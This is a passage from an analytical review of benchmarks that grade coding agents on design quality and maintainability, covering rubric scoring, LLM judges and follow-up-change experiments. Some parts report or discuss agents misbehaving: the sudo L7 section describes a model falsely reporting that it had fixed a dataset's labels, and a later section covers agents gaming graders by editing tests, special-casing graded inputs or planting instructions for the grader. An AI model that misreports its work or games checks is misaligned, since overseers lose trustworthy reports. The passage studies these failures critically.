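The new version separates the models much better, with scores spanning 28 points, up from 11. But it is hard to say how much of the difference is taste, because the score mixes correctness with quality. A well-designed patch with one bug gets zero, the same as a patch that does nothing useful. A score of 45 percent could come from a model that clears every blocker on half the tasks and earns 90 percent of the available weight on those, or from one that succeeds more often but writes less tidy code, clearing every blocker on 60 percent of tasks and earning 75 percent of the weight.

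Version 2.0 makes this harder to work out. Tasks have 43 percent more blockers, and Cognition put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a thorough agent fixes both. A careful engineer would do that, but it is a matter of correctness. Adding blockers also lowers scores by itself. If a model meets each blocker 95 percent of the time, independently, it meets all of them on 60 percent of tasks with 10 blockers and on 49 percent with 14. To isolate taste, Cognition would have to report how often working patches fail a design blocker, which the published totals don't show.

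Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which weaknesses the benchmark exposes. It keeps the tasks private for a good reason, to prevent models from training on them, but this means outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable.

### Other rubrics and their weights

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), from the data-labelling company Surge AI, grades an agent's conduct as well as its patch. The name refers to the rank of staff engineer, well above programmers who only carry out defined tasks. Staff engineers wrote the 60 tasks, 38 of which are set in private production code. The requests are as vague as real ones, such as "Make this faster". A language model reads the whole session and the agent's final report, runs the code, and gives a verdict on each criterion, of which the median task has 22.

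Each task's author labels its criteria by severity, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest classes, "crux" and "critical". The grader does not receive the labels. More than half of the 374 must-pass criteria test something other than whether the code works.

But relatively few of the must-pass criteria concern taste. Heiner and colleagues tag each criterion with one or more of eight kinds of behaviour. "Engineering craft", which covers design and maintainability but also reliability and security, applies to 53 of the must-pass criteria. "Practical judgment", which includes reusing what exists and avoiding needless complexity, applies to 14. Together they cover at most 18 percent of the total, since some criteria may carry both tags. Truthful reporting alone applies to 66. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of a dataset's fraud labels than Claude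 Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it said it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Honest reporting matters in an engineer, but it doesn't affect how easy the code will be to change.

Another case is about taste. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, with 267 passing tests, but the app already had the feature, and Opus had seen its code during the task. The project would have had two systems to keep consistent. The work would have passed ordinary tests, and a reviewer who saw only the patch might also have missed the duplication.

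On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, which Cognition's eight-model comparison did not include, passed 52.2 percent of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6 percent and Opus 5.5 46.1 percent. Thirteen of the 19 models passed less than 19 percent. Heiner and colleagues built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

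*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that a program can check. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers, wrote 100 tasks, each with criteria whose weights add up to 1. A patch that fails a criterion marked as a "blocker" keeps its partial credit only up to a cap, for example 0.60. A few tasks have "gates", such as a requirement to leave the project's tests untouched, and failing a gate reduces the score to zero.

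The choice of rule can greatly change a patch's score. If a patch earns 90 percent of the weight but misses one blocker, FrontierCode would give it 0, ExpertCrowd-SWE with a cap of 0.60 would give it 0.60, and a plain weighted average would give it 0.90. No one rule is best in every case. A zero makes sense if the maintainer would refuse the patch, but it discards the grader's findings about the rest of the patch.

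Language models decide only 0.85 percent of the total weight in ExpertCrowd-SWE, and 90 of the 100 tasks use no language model for grading, which makes the grades easy to reproduce. But the programmed checks mostly test the software through its public interface and are designed not to examine how the code works inside, so that any reasonable solution can earn full credit. Such checks would give the two `LOG_WARNING()` patches the same mark. Vrdoljak and colleagues told authors to ask whether they would merge the change, but the resulting grade mostly measures how thoroughly correct the change is.

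Five models appear on both the sudo L7 and the ExpertCrowd-SWE leaderboards, and Cognition's comparison for FrontierCode 2.0 includes two of them. Their scores show how much the choice of benchmark can matter:

| | FrontierCode 2.0 | sudo L7 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 32.2% | 46.5% |
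| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 10.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | – | 16.7% | 33.5% |

GPT-6 Astra is level with Fable 5.1 on sudo L7 but 17 points ahead on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The different tasks and the software that ran the agents may explain some of this discrepancy. The 15-point gap between Opus and Astra on sudo L7 could be partly chance, since each model made only three attempts at 60 tasks. Still, these columns don't establish a general ranking of taste.

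In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 129 tasks from real sessions between users and coding agents, then examined the reasons people gave for preferring one result over another. Experts turned these reasons into 11 dimensions, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and weighted accuracy at 50 percent, code quality at 35 percent and user experience at 15 percent.

These weights reflect what experts thought users value, and different weights would produce different winners. Running in the OpenHands agent software, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on code quality (93.0 against 92.0) but lower overall, mainly because of user experience. A team building a shared library would probably care more about the code quality score, while someone who wants a small app for personal use would care more about the overall score. None of these four benchmarks estimated its weights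 from records of which faults later took up the most time, which would be a less arbitrary method if the purpose is to predict maintenance cost.

### Testing structure by program

A program can also inspect the design directly. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that a programmer could satisfy through either a sound design or a tempting shortcut. A solution has to pass hidden tests that check whether the software works, as well as a second hidden program that checks for signs of the shortcut.

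In the simplest case, the agent has to extend an `add` function from integers to three more types of number, over three successive requests. Most agents wrote a separate copy for each type:

```cpp
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
// and so on for each type
```

The structural test requires a single general version:

```cpp
template <typename Number>
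Number add(Number x, Number y) { return x + y; }
```

Seventeen of the 23 configurations (a model together with the way it was run) gave working answers that failed this test. The general version needs no edit when somebody wants a fifth type, which fits Beck's idea that design matters with respect to a particular change. But it also accepts values that aren't numbers, including text strings, which it would join together. A maintainer who expects no more types might reasonably prefer four explicit lines. The tradeoff is small, but the structural test accepts only the general version, so agents that write the explicit lines fail.

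In a harder case, which no configuration solved, the task is to add a short text form for filters, such as `status=open`, to a program that already has code for reading and validating filters. A good solution converts the text into the existing internal form and passes it on. The shortcut is to write a second parser with its own rules, which somebody would have to keep consistent with the first.

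Across all 483 results, one for each configuration on each case, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both kinds of test | 175 | 36.2% |
| Worked but failed the structural test | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed only the functional tests | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 8.7% |

The 64 results in the second row matter most for measuring taste, because an ordinary benchmark would have counted them as successes. They make up 27 percent of the 239 results that worked, but 48 of the 64 come from three of the 21 cases, including the `add` function. Zhu and colleagues designed the cases to expose shortcuts, so neither percentage estimates how common bad structure is in everyday AI-written code.

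The overall success rate of 36.2 percent is even less useful as a measure of taste, because most failures involved code that didn't work. Unusually, the agents could read the project but not compile it or run tests. The low scores for particular design skills have the same problem. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded on the two cases about limiting dependencies, but Zhu and colleagues report that the failures there were often half-finished refactorings that broke the program. The best configurations, based on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 12 cases. Both models are from early 2026, and each configuration had only one try per case.

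The structural tests also rely on matching specific text. For the filter case, one check searches the new code for `std::stoi` and `std::isdigit`, standard functions for handling numbers in text, as a sign that the agent wrote its own parser. A second parser that used a different library function would escape that check, though other checks might catch it. Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses until the tests reliably separated them. They can be confident about the solutions they thought of, but a good design they didn't anticipate could still fail.

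*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 92 general rules for Python code instead of tests tailored to each case. The rules cover documentation, error handling, outdated libraries, coding style and "logic patterns", such as keeping cyclomatic complexity at 10 or below. The 188 tasks come from merged pull requests that improved existing code without adding features. A program checks that the code has kept its important behaviour, then counts how many more rules it satisfies than before.

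No configuration preserved the required behaviour in more than 70 percent of its valid outputs. Among outputs that did, the average gain in logic patterns was between 0.0 and 1.3 for the agents, compared with 1.5 for the developers' own revisions. Xue and colleagues treat the gap as a weakness of the agents, but the developers' gain was also small. The score is a share of 14 rules, so these figures are presumably percentage points, and one more satisfied rule would add about 7. The developers' revisions, which project maintainers had merged, therefore satisfied only about a fifth of one extra rule on average. Either these revisions hardly improved the logic or they improved it in ways the rules do not detect, so an agent's smaller gain is weak evidence of worse judgment.

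### Agreement with developers' past choices

Researchers can also use a merged refactoring as a standard by asking whether an agent would have made the same change, rather than by counting rules. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 large refactorings from 87 open-source repositories in six languages. Each refactoring changed about 92 files and 2,600 lines on average.

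Each refactoring comes with patterns that a program can search for. Some describe code that the developers removed, such as calls to an old helper function, and others describe code they added. A language model wrote the patterns, and a program confirmed that those for removed code match only before the real refactoring and those for added code match only after it. Another filter discarded patterns that enforce arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a class. The agent's score on a task is the share of patterns it gets right, or zero if its changes break the project's tests.

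Thillen and colleagues gave agents two versions of each task. One describes the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The other names only an area that needs improvement, in about 38 characters. The best agent, running GPT-5.2, did very differently on the two:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Carry out a refactoring described in detail | 69.6% |
| Find and carry out one, given only an area | 7.9% |
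| Write a plan first, then carry it out | 15.1% |
| Write several plans, of which a judge that knew the real refactoring picked the closest | 20.6% |

The first two rows separate editing skill from design judgment better than any other result here, because they share the same agent, projects and scoring. GPT-5.2 could usually make a change across dozens of files once somebody had described it, but it rarely came up with the same change itself. Planning nearly doubled the score, so some of the shortfall came from starting to edit too soon. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models may do better.

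Differing from the original developers often need not show worse taste. The developers knew what they planned to build next, and 38 characters can't convey that. Thillen and colleagues also acknowledge that the developers' refactoring may have been only one of several good options. Merged code isn't always the best available either. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project originally merged, partly because audits of that code kept finding cases it had missed.

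The low average can't be explained by agents choosing a different design, though. About 78 percent of the patterns describe code to remove, so an agent that removed all the same code but replaced it with a different design would still score around 78 percent on a typical task. An average of 7.9 percent therefore means that the agents mostly left the old code in place, because they either worked on something else or changed very little. Working on something else could be a legitimate difference in priorities, but when Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the patches, they also found faults that no difference in priorities would excuse. Some agents fixed a conspicuous typo and ignored the wider problem. Others added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, or ran a crude search-and-replace that left the code broken.

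The benchmark has no human baseline. Other experienced developers, given the same 38 characters and the same repository, might match the original refactoring half the time, or as rarely as GPT-5.2 did. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of patches that their own projects had merged, and choosing a refactoring from scratch leaves much more room for disagreement than approving one. Without that comparison, the 7.9 percent figure shows only that agents choose differently from the developers. The evidence that they sometimes choose worse comes from the individual cases.

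### Language models as judges

FrontierCode, sudo L7 and Trace2Eval all use language models to judge at least some of their criteria. Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its scores with the average or median of several people's scores. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) shows that this comparison can make a judge look better than it is.

The comparison is uneven because the judge's scores are compared with a median, while each person's scores are compared with those of other individuals, which are noisier. He and colleagues fixed this by holding out each person in turn and comparing that person's scores with the median of the rest. They reanalysed three earlier datasets. Two were about written descriptions of code, and the third was about code itself, with nine computer science students rating the readability of 124 Java snippets.

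The table shows agreement with the median student on the readability data, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha can be read like kappa, but it counts near misses as partial agreement.

| | All 124 snippets | 59 where students mostly agreed | 56 where they partly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out student | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
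| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Mistral Large's 0.28 is lower than the fairer human figure of 0.40, though with so few snippets that difference could be chance. It is higher than the students' agreement among themselves, which was 0.23. The three newer models did significantly worse than a student overall, and where the students only partly agreed, the models' scores were no better than random. SE-Jury and CodeVisionary, which combine several judgments from a smaller model, did about as well as a student. But SE-Jury did no better than chance at judging how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, so combining judgments isn't a general solution.

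The students disagreed strongly about the other nine snippets, which are too few to compare judges on. In the larger dataset of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed fairly well with the median rating (0.41 to 0.45) on items where the three raters all gave different scores, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. This apparently superhuman judgment is mostly an effect of choosing those items. If two people rate something 1 and 5, anyone who answers 3 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's position and selected items on which the other raters disagreed, the human showed a similar lead.

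The readability results don't settle how well language models apply a good rubric. The raters were students, and a single readability score is a very vague measure. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently harsher than people, even if it ranks the code in the same order. Narrow criteria should be easier to apply. In Heiner and colleagues' study of graders, three candidate models each agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86 percent of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85 percent.

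This is encouraging, but when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before making their own decision, which probably raised their agreement with each other and with the models. Surge AI also chose a model to grade the leaderboard that is not among the three in the published comparison. Finally, the 85 percent figure doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If each rater passed 70 percent of criteria, it would correspond to a kappa of 0.64, but if each passed 85 percent, kappa would be only 0.41.

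Small grading errors also add up when an attempt must meet every must-pass criterion. The average sudo L7 task has about six. A grader that randomly failed 5 percent of the criteria an attempt had met would fail 26 percent of the attempts that deserved to pass. Combining several independent gradings of each attempt would reduce this if the mistakes are random, but not if the grader consistently misapplies a criterion.

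### Optimising against the grade

A grade that describes today's models well may stop working once developers train models to score higher on it. Researchers at Surge AI have already used expert rubrics as rewards in training, and Thillen and colleagues suggest that agreement with past refactorings could serve as a training signal.

Benchmark designers have put most of their effort into preventing outright cheating. sudo L7 adds the rubric to the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished, and its grader ignores any instructions the agent leaves behind. Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their graders with deliberately bad patches on some tasks, including patches that edit the tests or recognise the graded inputs and treat them specially. They also tried alternative valid solutions on 35 of the 100 tasks, to catch graders that accept only the author's design. By contrast, the project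 page for *Needle in the Repo* publishes the code of the structural tests, so anyone can inspect them, but a developer could also train a model to avoid the exact patterns they detect.

Keeping criteria secret prevents a model from learning the answers to particular tasks, but does less to prevent it from learning what graders generally like. A model trained on thousands of similar rubrics might learn to write the comments, tests and careful-sounding reports that raise its score, without choosing better designs. This would be hard to detect from the benchmark alone, because the score would rise whether or not the designs improved.

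Shi and colleagues provide the closest evidence, although they gave agents feedback instead of training them. After grading each result, they turned its faults into repair instructions, had the same agent revise its work, and graded it again with the same rubric. Scores rose by an average of 10 points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Repeating the original request without feedback helped less. Some of the repairs were plainly real improvements. For example, one agent had built the inner workings of a workflow-management app but left a placeholder for the interface, and after the feedback it added working pages and forms.

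The code-quality scores are harder to interpret. After revision, all 19 lay between 92.8 and 99.3 percent, which leaves little room to distinguish good code from excellent. The revision instructions and the grades came from the same rubric, so some increase was almost inevitable, as with CodeScene's refactoring tool. In the 18 combinations with task-by-task figures, about a fifth of the results scored lower after revision. In a fairer test, maintainers who had never seen the rubric would compare the two versions without knowing which was which. If they preferred the revised code about as often as the scores imply, the rubric would still be a useful measure of quality, at least when code is optimised for it this mildly.

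The maintainers' opinion would still be a forecast, because none of these benchmark studies reports whether code with a higher grade takes less time to change later or leads to fewer defects. Needle in the Repo comes nearest. In 11 of its cases the agent has to build on its own earlier code, and the average success rate in those was 20.6 percent, compared with 53.5 percent in the single-step cases. But longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, whatever the design, and Needle in the Repo did not compare agents that started from well-structured code with agents that started from badly structured code. FrontierCode has pairs of patches that both work but differ on a design criterion, and these could be used for such a comparison. Somebody would have to give each version to a maintainer or an agent, request the same new feature, and record how long it took.

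## Experiments that test how code and decisions turn out later

Several research groups have run similar experiments, with people or agents making the changes. If the same change takes 60 minutes in one version of a program and 80 minutes in another, the second version adds 20 minutes to that change. This difference measures Beck's criterion directly, but it is slow to collect and noisy because developers differ so much in speed.

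### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. Participants worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. In phase 1, developers extended its recipe search to account for time, producing 39 solutions with AI tools and 37 without. In phase 2, 75 other developers each took over one of these solutions and, without using AI, extended the search to account for cost as well. The researchers chose at random which of them got AI-assisted code.

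| Phase 2 result | AI-assisted code (40 people) | Other code (35 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 point) |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

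Chance could explain all of these differences, but with 75 people, the experiment can rule out only a large harm. The interval for time extends to 38 minutes slower, which is 22 percent of the control group's median. A separate Bayesian analysis estimated that inheriting code from a habitual AI user reduced the time by 13 percent, after adjusting for that user's skill in Java, with a 95 percent interval from 46 percent less time to 33 percent more. A slowdown of more than about a third is unlikely, but one of 10 or 20 percent would fit the data. If every change took 20 percent longer, a team of ten would do the work of eight or nine.

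Even that upper limit depends on the analysis's prior assumptions. The probability that AI-assisted code saved time for the next developer was 76 percent under neutral assumptions and less than 40 percent under pessimistic ones. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in phase 2 but had 75, which gave them only a 17 percent chance of detecting a small effect.

Much of the recorded time also had little to do with the inherited code. About half of the participants took breaks, and most of those who did later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. Many complained about setting up Java and the project's other tools. One developer, whose recorded time was 90 minutes, wrote that the code changes probably took less than five. If worse code had doubled those five minutes, the total would have risen by about 6 percent, which an experiment of this size could not detect.

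The random draw applied only to phase 2. In phase 1, people who preferred AI tools used them and the others did not. The AI group also had more Java beginners. If beginners write code that is harder to extend, the AI tools may have offset some of that difficulty, and comparing the two groups would understate the tools' benefit.

The experiment also covers only one later change. In phase 2, 55 percent of the people with AI-assisted code made an overly complex method worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. Seven people in the first group and one in the second introduced a long compound condition. Typically, the code already checked the search text and the time, and the new developer added cost to the same condition. This is quick to do with three criteria but might become a problem with six. But the people with AI-assisted code also removed overly complex methods more often (20 percent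 against 9), and where a habitual AI user had written the original, CodeHealth was slightly higher at the end in the Bayesian analysis.

The data are from October 2024 to January 2025. The most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. The finding therefore provides little evidence about agent-written code that nobody has read closely, because these developers wrote their code with AI help and presumably understood it.

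### SlopCodeBench and code that grows

Agents can easily repeat this kind of exercise, so experiments with them can cover more than one later change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests, and the specifications describe only the program's external behavior, which leaves the code's structure up to the agent.

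In one problem, agents build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third matches patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth can fix what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes the rules for Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth.

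None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, though stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). This standard is harsh because the tests accumulate, so an early mistake fails every later checkpoint if the agent never repairs it. If we count only the tests of each checkpoint's core features, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8 percent.

Orlanski and colleagues also computed two scores for the code at each checkpoint. The first, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass from its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines:

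mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 19 × 10 = 190. The small ones have 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 160 together. Erosion is 190 / 350, or about 0.54.

Splitting the large function in half gives two functions with a complexity of 10. Neither is above the threshold, so erosion falls to zero, whether or not the split makes sense. The ISO/IEC complexity score has the same loophole. Erosion also depends on the rest of the program. With a hundred small functions instead of ten, the original large function would give an erosion of only 0.11. A model could therefore reduce erosion just by adding simple functions.

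The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern, 40 are duplicated, and 10 are counted in both groups, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10) / 200 = 0.40.

Both scores usually got worse as the programs grew. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one problem, the `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a helper. Erosion detects this fault, which would force anyone changing how the program reads its options to edit all seven pairs.

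Average erosion fell in newer OpenAI models, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly in Anthropic's Opus models, from 0.70 for version 4.5 to 0.76 for version 4.7. Current models could have quite different scores.

### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether human-written code does the same by computing both scores for 473 open-source Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history.

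| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The gaps are large, but several things about the comparison exaggerate them or make them hard to interpret. Nobody gave human programmers the 36 problems. The agents wrote new command-line tools and small services, while the repositories include frameworks with up to two million lines, and one long function makes up a much larger share of a small program. Erosion was about the same in hobby projects as in famous ones, which is some evidence against an effect of size, but popularity is only a rough guide to size. The researchers based the verbosity score's patterns partly on faults they had seen in AI-written code, so the comparison will tend to find more faults there. Each step for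 an agent is a whole new specification, while each step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain any amount of work.

Individual repositories also show that a bad score doesn't always mean bad code. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. The scientific library SciPy has an erosion of 0.44, twice that of the web framework Flask, but some numerical methods require code that handles many cases.

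### Prompts that ask for better code

If agents write sprawling code only because nobody asked for anything better, asking for better code should fix it. The researchers tried an "anti-slop" prompt that told the agent to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and variables used only once. This table compares it with the plain prompt, using averages over all checkpoints. These averages show larger reductions in erosion than those in the paper's abstract.

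| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passing every test | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

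The prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, to well below the human average. The code started out better, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, had a similar but smaller effect.

The fourth column matters more for judging the scores. If low erosion made code easier to extend, the agents with cleaner code should have done better at later checkpoints. They did no better, and GPT-5.5 did worse, passing 18 checkpoints, down from 29. That drop could be partly chance, since there was one run of each kind. The extra instructions may also have distracted the model from getting the program right, which could have hidden a real benefit of cleaner structure. But the prompt described much the same faults that the scores count, so the better scores show that the agents followed the instructions,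 not that the code became easier to change.

### Whether bad structure causes later failures

Orlanski and colleagues also checked how well measures of the code at one checkpoint predict the agent's results at the next.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
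| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed. It also only weakly predicts what that change will cost, accounting for under 3 percent of the variation, while line count accounts for about 25 percent. El Emam and Sjøberg found similar results for human maintainers. Even the line-count result doesn't show that longer code raises the cost, because later checkpoints have both longer code and harder specifications.

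To find a cause, researchers have to vary the code and keep the next task the same. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task and had a model rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests and did not accidentally solve the task. An agent then attempted each task once on the developers' code and once on the rewritten code.

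Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models on four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other, and in 64 percent of these it succeeded on the human-written version. Each attempt ran only once, so luck explains some of the 454 cases, but luck alone would have split them about evenly.

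Something about the rewritten code therefore made the next task harder, but Patel and colleagues found that structural metrics such as cyclomatic complexity generally failed to explain which version did better. The clearest signals were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Suppose the developers' function rejects an empty file name and the agent's version accepts it. If no existing test covers that case, both versions pass, but a later feature that relies on the rejection will fail on the agent's version. Part of the gap therefore comes from hidden differences in behaviour, not design. The models' training data may also have included the developers' code, and even the eventual fix, which would make the human version easier for them to work with.

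In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hidden failures from bad structure. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each, drawn from 50 Python repositories. An agent makes each of the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' version of the earlier work and once from its own. The researchers compared 1,996 such pairs, using five coding systems with two models each.

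On average the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95 percent interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they solved fewer in all ten combinations. But two thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed hidden tests from an earlier change. In one example, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting a file into lines, then reused it in the next task and failed again. Among pairs in which the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better.

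SWE-Maintain found no penalty for working code. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Patel and colleagues, whose agent-written code had also passed its tests, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Patel and colleagues always had the agent rewrite the functions that the next task would touch, where any hidden difference was most likely to cause trouble. SWE-Maintain's repositories are small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, and a typical change touched 17 lines. Its hidden tests may also have caught more of the faulty behaviour. My reading would be wrong if structure had too little time to matter, and two later changes are far fewer than a real project goes through.

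A more direct test of structure keeps the task fixed and varies only how clean the code is. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) does this with 33 tasks and six pairs of cleaner and messier code. Cleaner code made no difference to whether the agent finished, but it reduced "the footprint the agent left doing it". If that result holds up, success rates alone don't show how bad structure affects an agent, and experiments should also record how much work the agent did. It is not yet known whether the savings build up over years of maintenance.

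### The choice of future changes

All of these results depend on which later changes the researchers requested. For example, the two `LOG_WARNING()` patches would differ in how hard they are to change only if somebody asked to change where the warnings go or whether they appear. The true effort of later changes is an average over every change the project will ever need, weighted by likelihood, and nobody can list those changes when the code is new.

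Orlanski and colleagues chose changes that would test a program's design, and dropped draft problems that did not. In their code-search problem, a plug-in system for languages helps because two later checkpoints add new languages. If the problem had covered only Python, that system would have been overbuilding, and an agent that left it out would have shown better judgment. Agents do well on such a benchmark if they prepare for the kind of growth it includes. A cautious designer who expects little growth does badly, even though many real programs hardly grow.

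Real project histories are a better source of changes because somebody wanted those changes, but researchers still have to choose among them. For SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues left out pure refactorings and commits that mixed unrelated modifications, and most of the changes they kept were small. These exclusions make the tests cleaner, but if Beck is right that big changes account for most of the cost, the sample has few of the changes that matter most.

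Tests drawn from a project's history may also favour the developers' code, since the developers, unlike the agent, often knew what was coming next. If their design made some feature too much work to attempt, that feature never appears in the history, so these tests will not reveal the weakness.

Experiments would be more informative if they requested several unrelated changes to the same code and reported the result for each change separately. Separate results would distinguish a design that makes one kind of change easy and another hard from a design that is mediocre for both. A maintainer could then decide which changes the project is likely to need.

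### Taste-Bench and decisions inside a task

An experiment can also test a single decision instead of the finished code. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SWE-Maintain, defines taste as an agent's ability to make good decisions in long tasks. Its benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions from recorded runs of AI agents, 390 about software engineering and 112 about machine-learning research. For each question, the model being tested reads the task and everything the agent had done up to some point, then chooses between two possible next steps.

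The researchers call such a point a fork, and they found forks in two ways. For 172 questions, they compared two attempts at the same task that had different outcomes, and had a language model locate where the attempts diverged. The right answer is the direction that led to the better outcome. The other 330 questions come from single runs in which an agent tried an approach, ran into an error, switched to another approach and succeeded. The abandoned approach is the wrong answer and its replacement is the right one.

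The language model proposed 4,657 forks and itself rejected all but 1,809, for example because a typing mistake explained the failure better than the decision did. Four other models then tried to answer each question from the wording of the two options alone. If all four succeeded, the researchers discarded the question as too easy, which left 729. Finally, the four models read the complete record, including the outcome, and the researchers kept only the 502 questions on which all four agreed with the label.

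Each model answers every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Guessing at random would score 25 percent on average, and always picking the first option would score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 59.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 55.5 percent.

The 25 percent baseline makes these scores look better than they are, because it is the score expected from a model that guesses anew each time it sees a question. A model that couldn't tell which option was better, but chose the same one in both orders, would score about 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same option in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions. It was right on 292 of those, or 65 percent, which is only moderately better than 50 percent.

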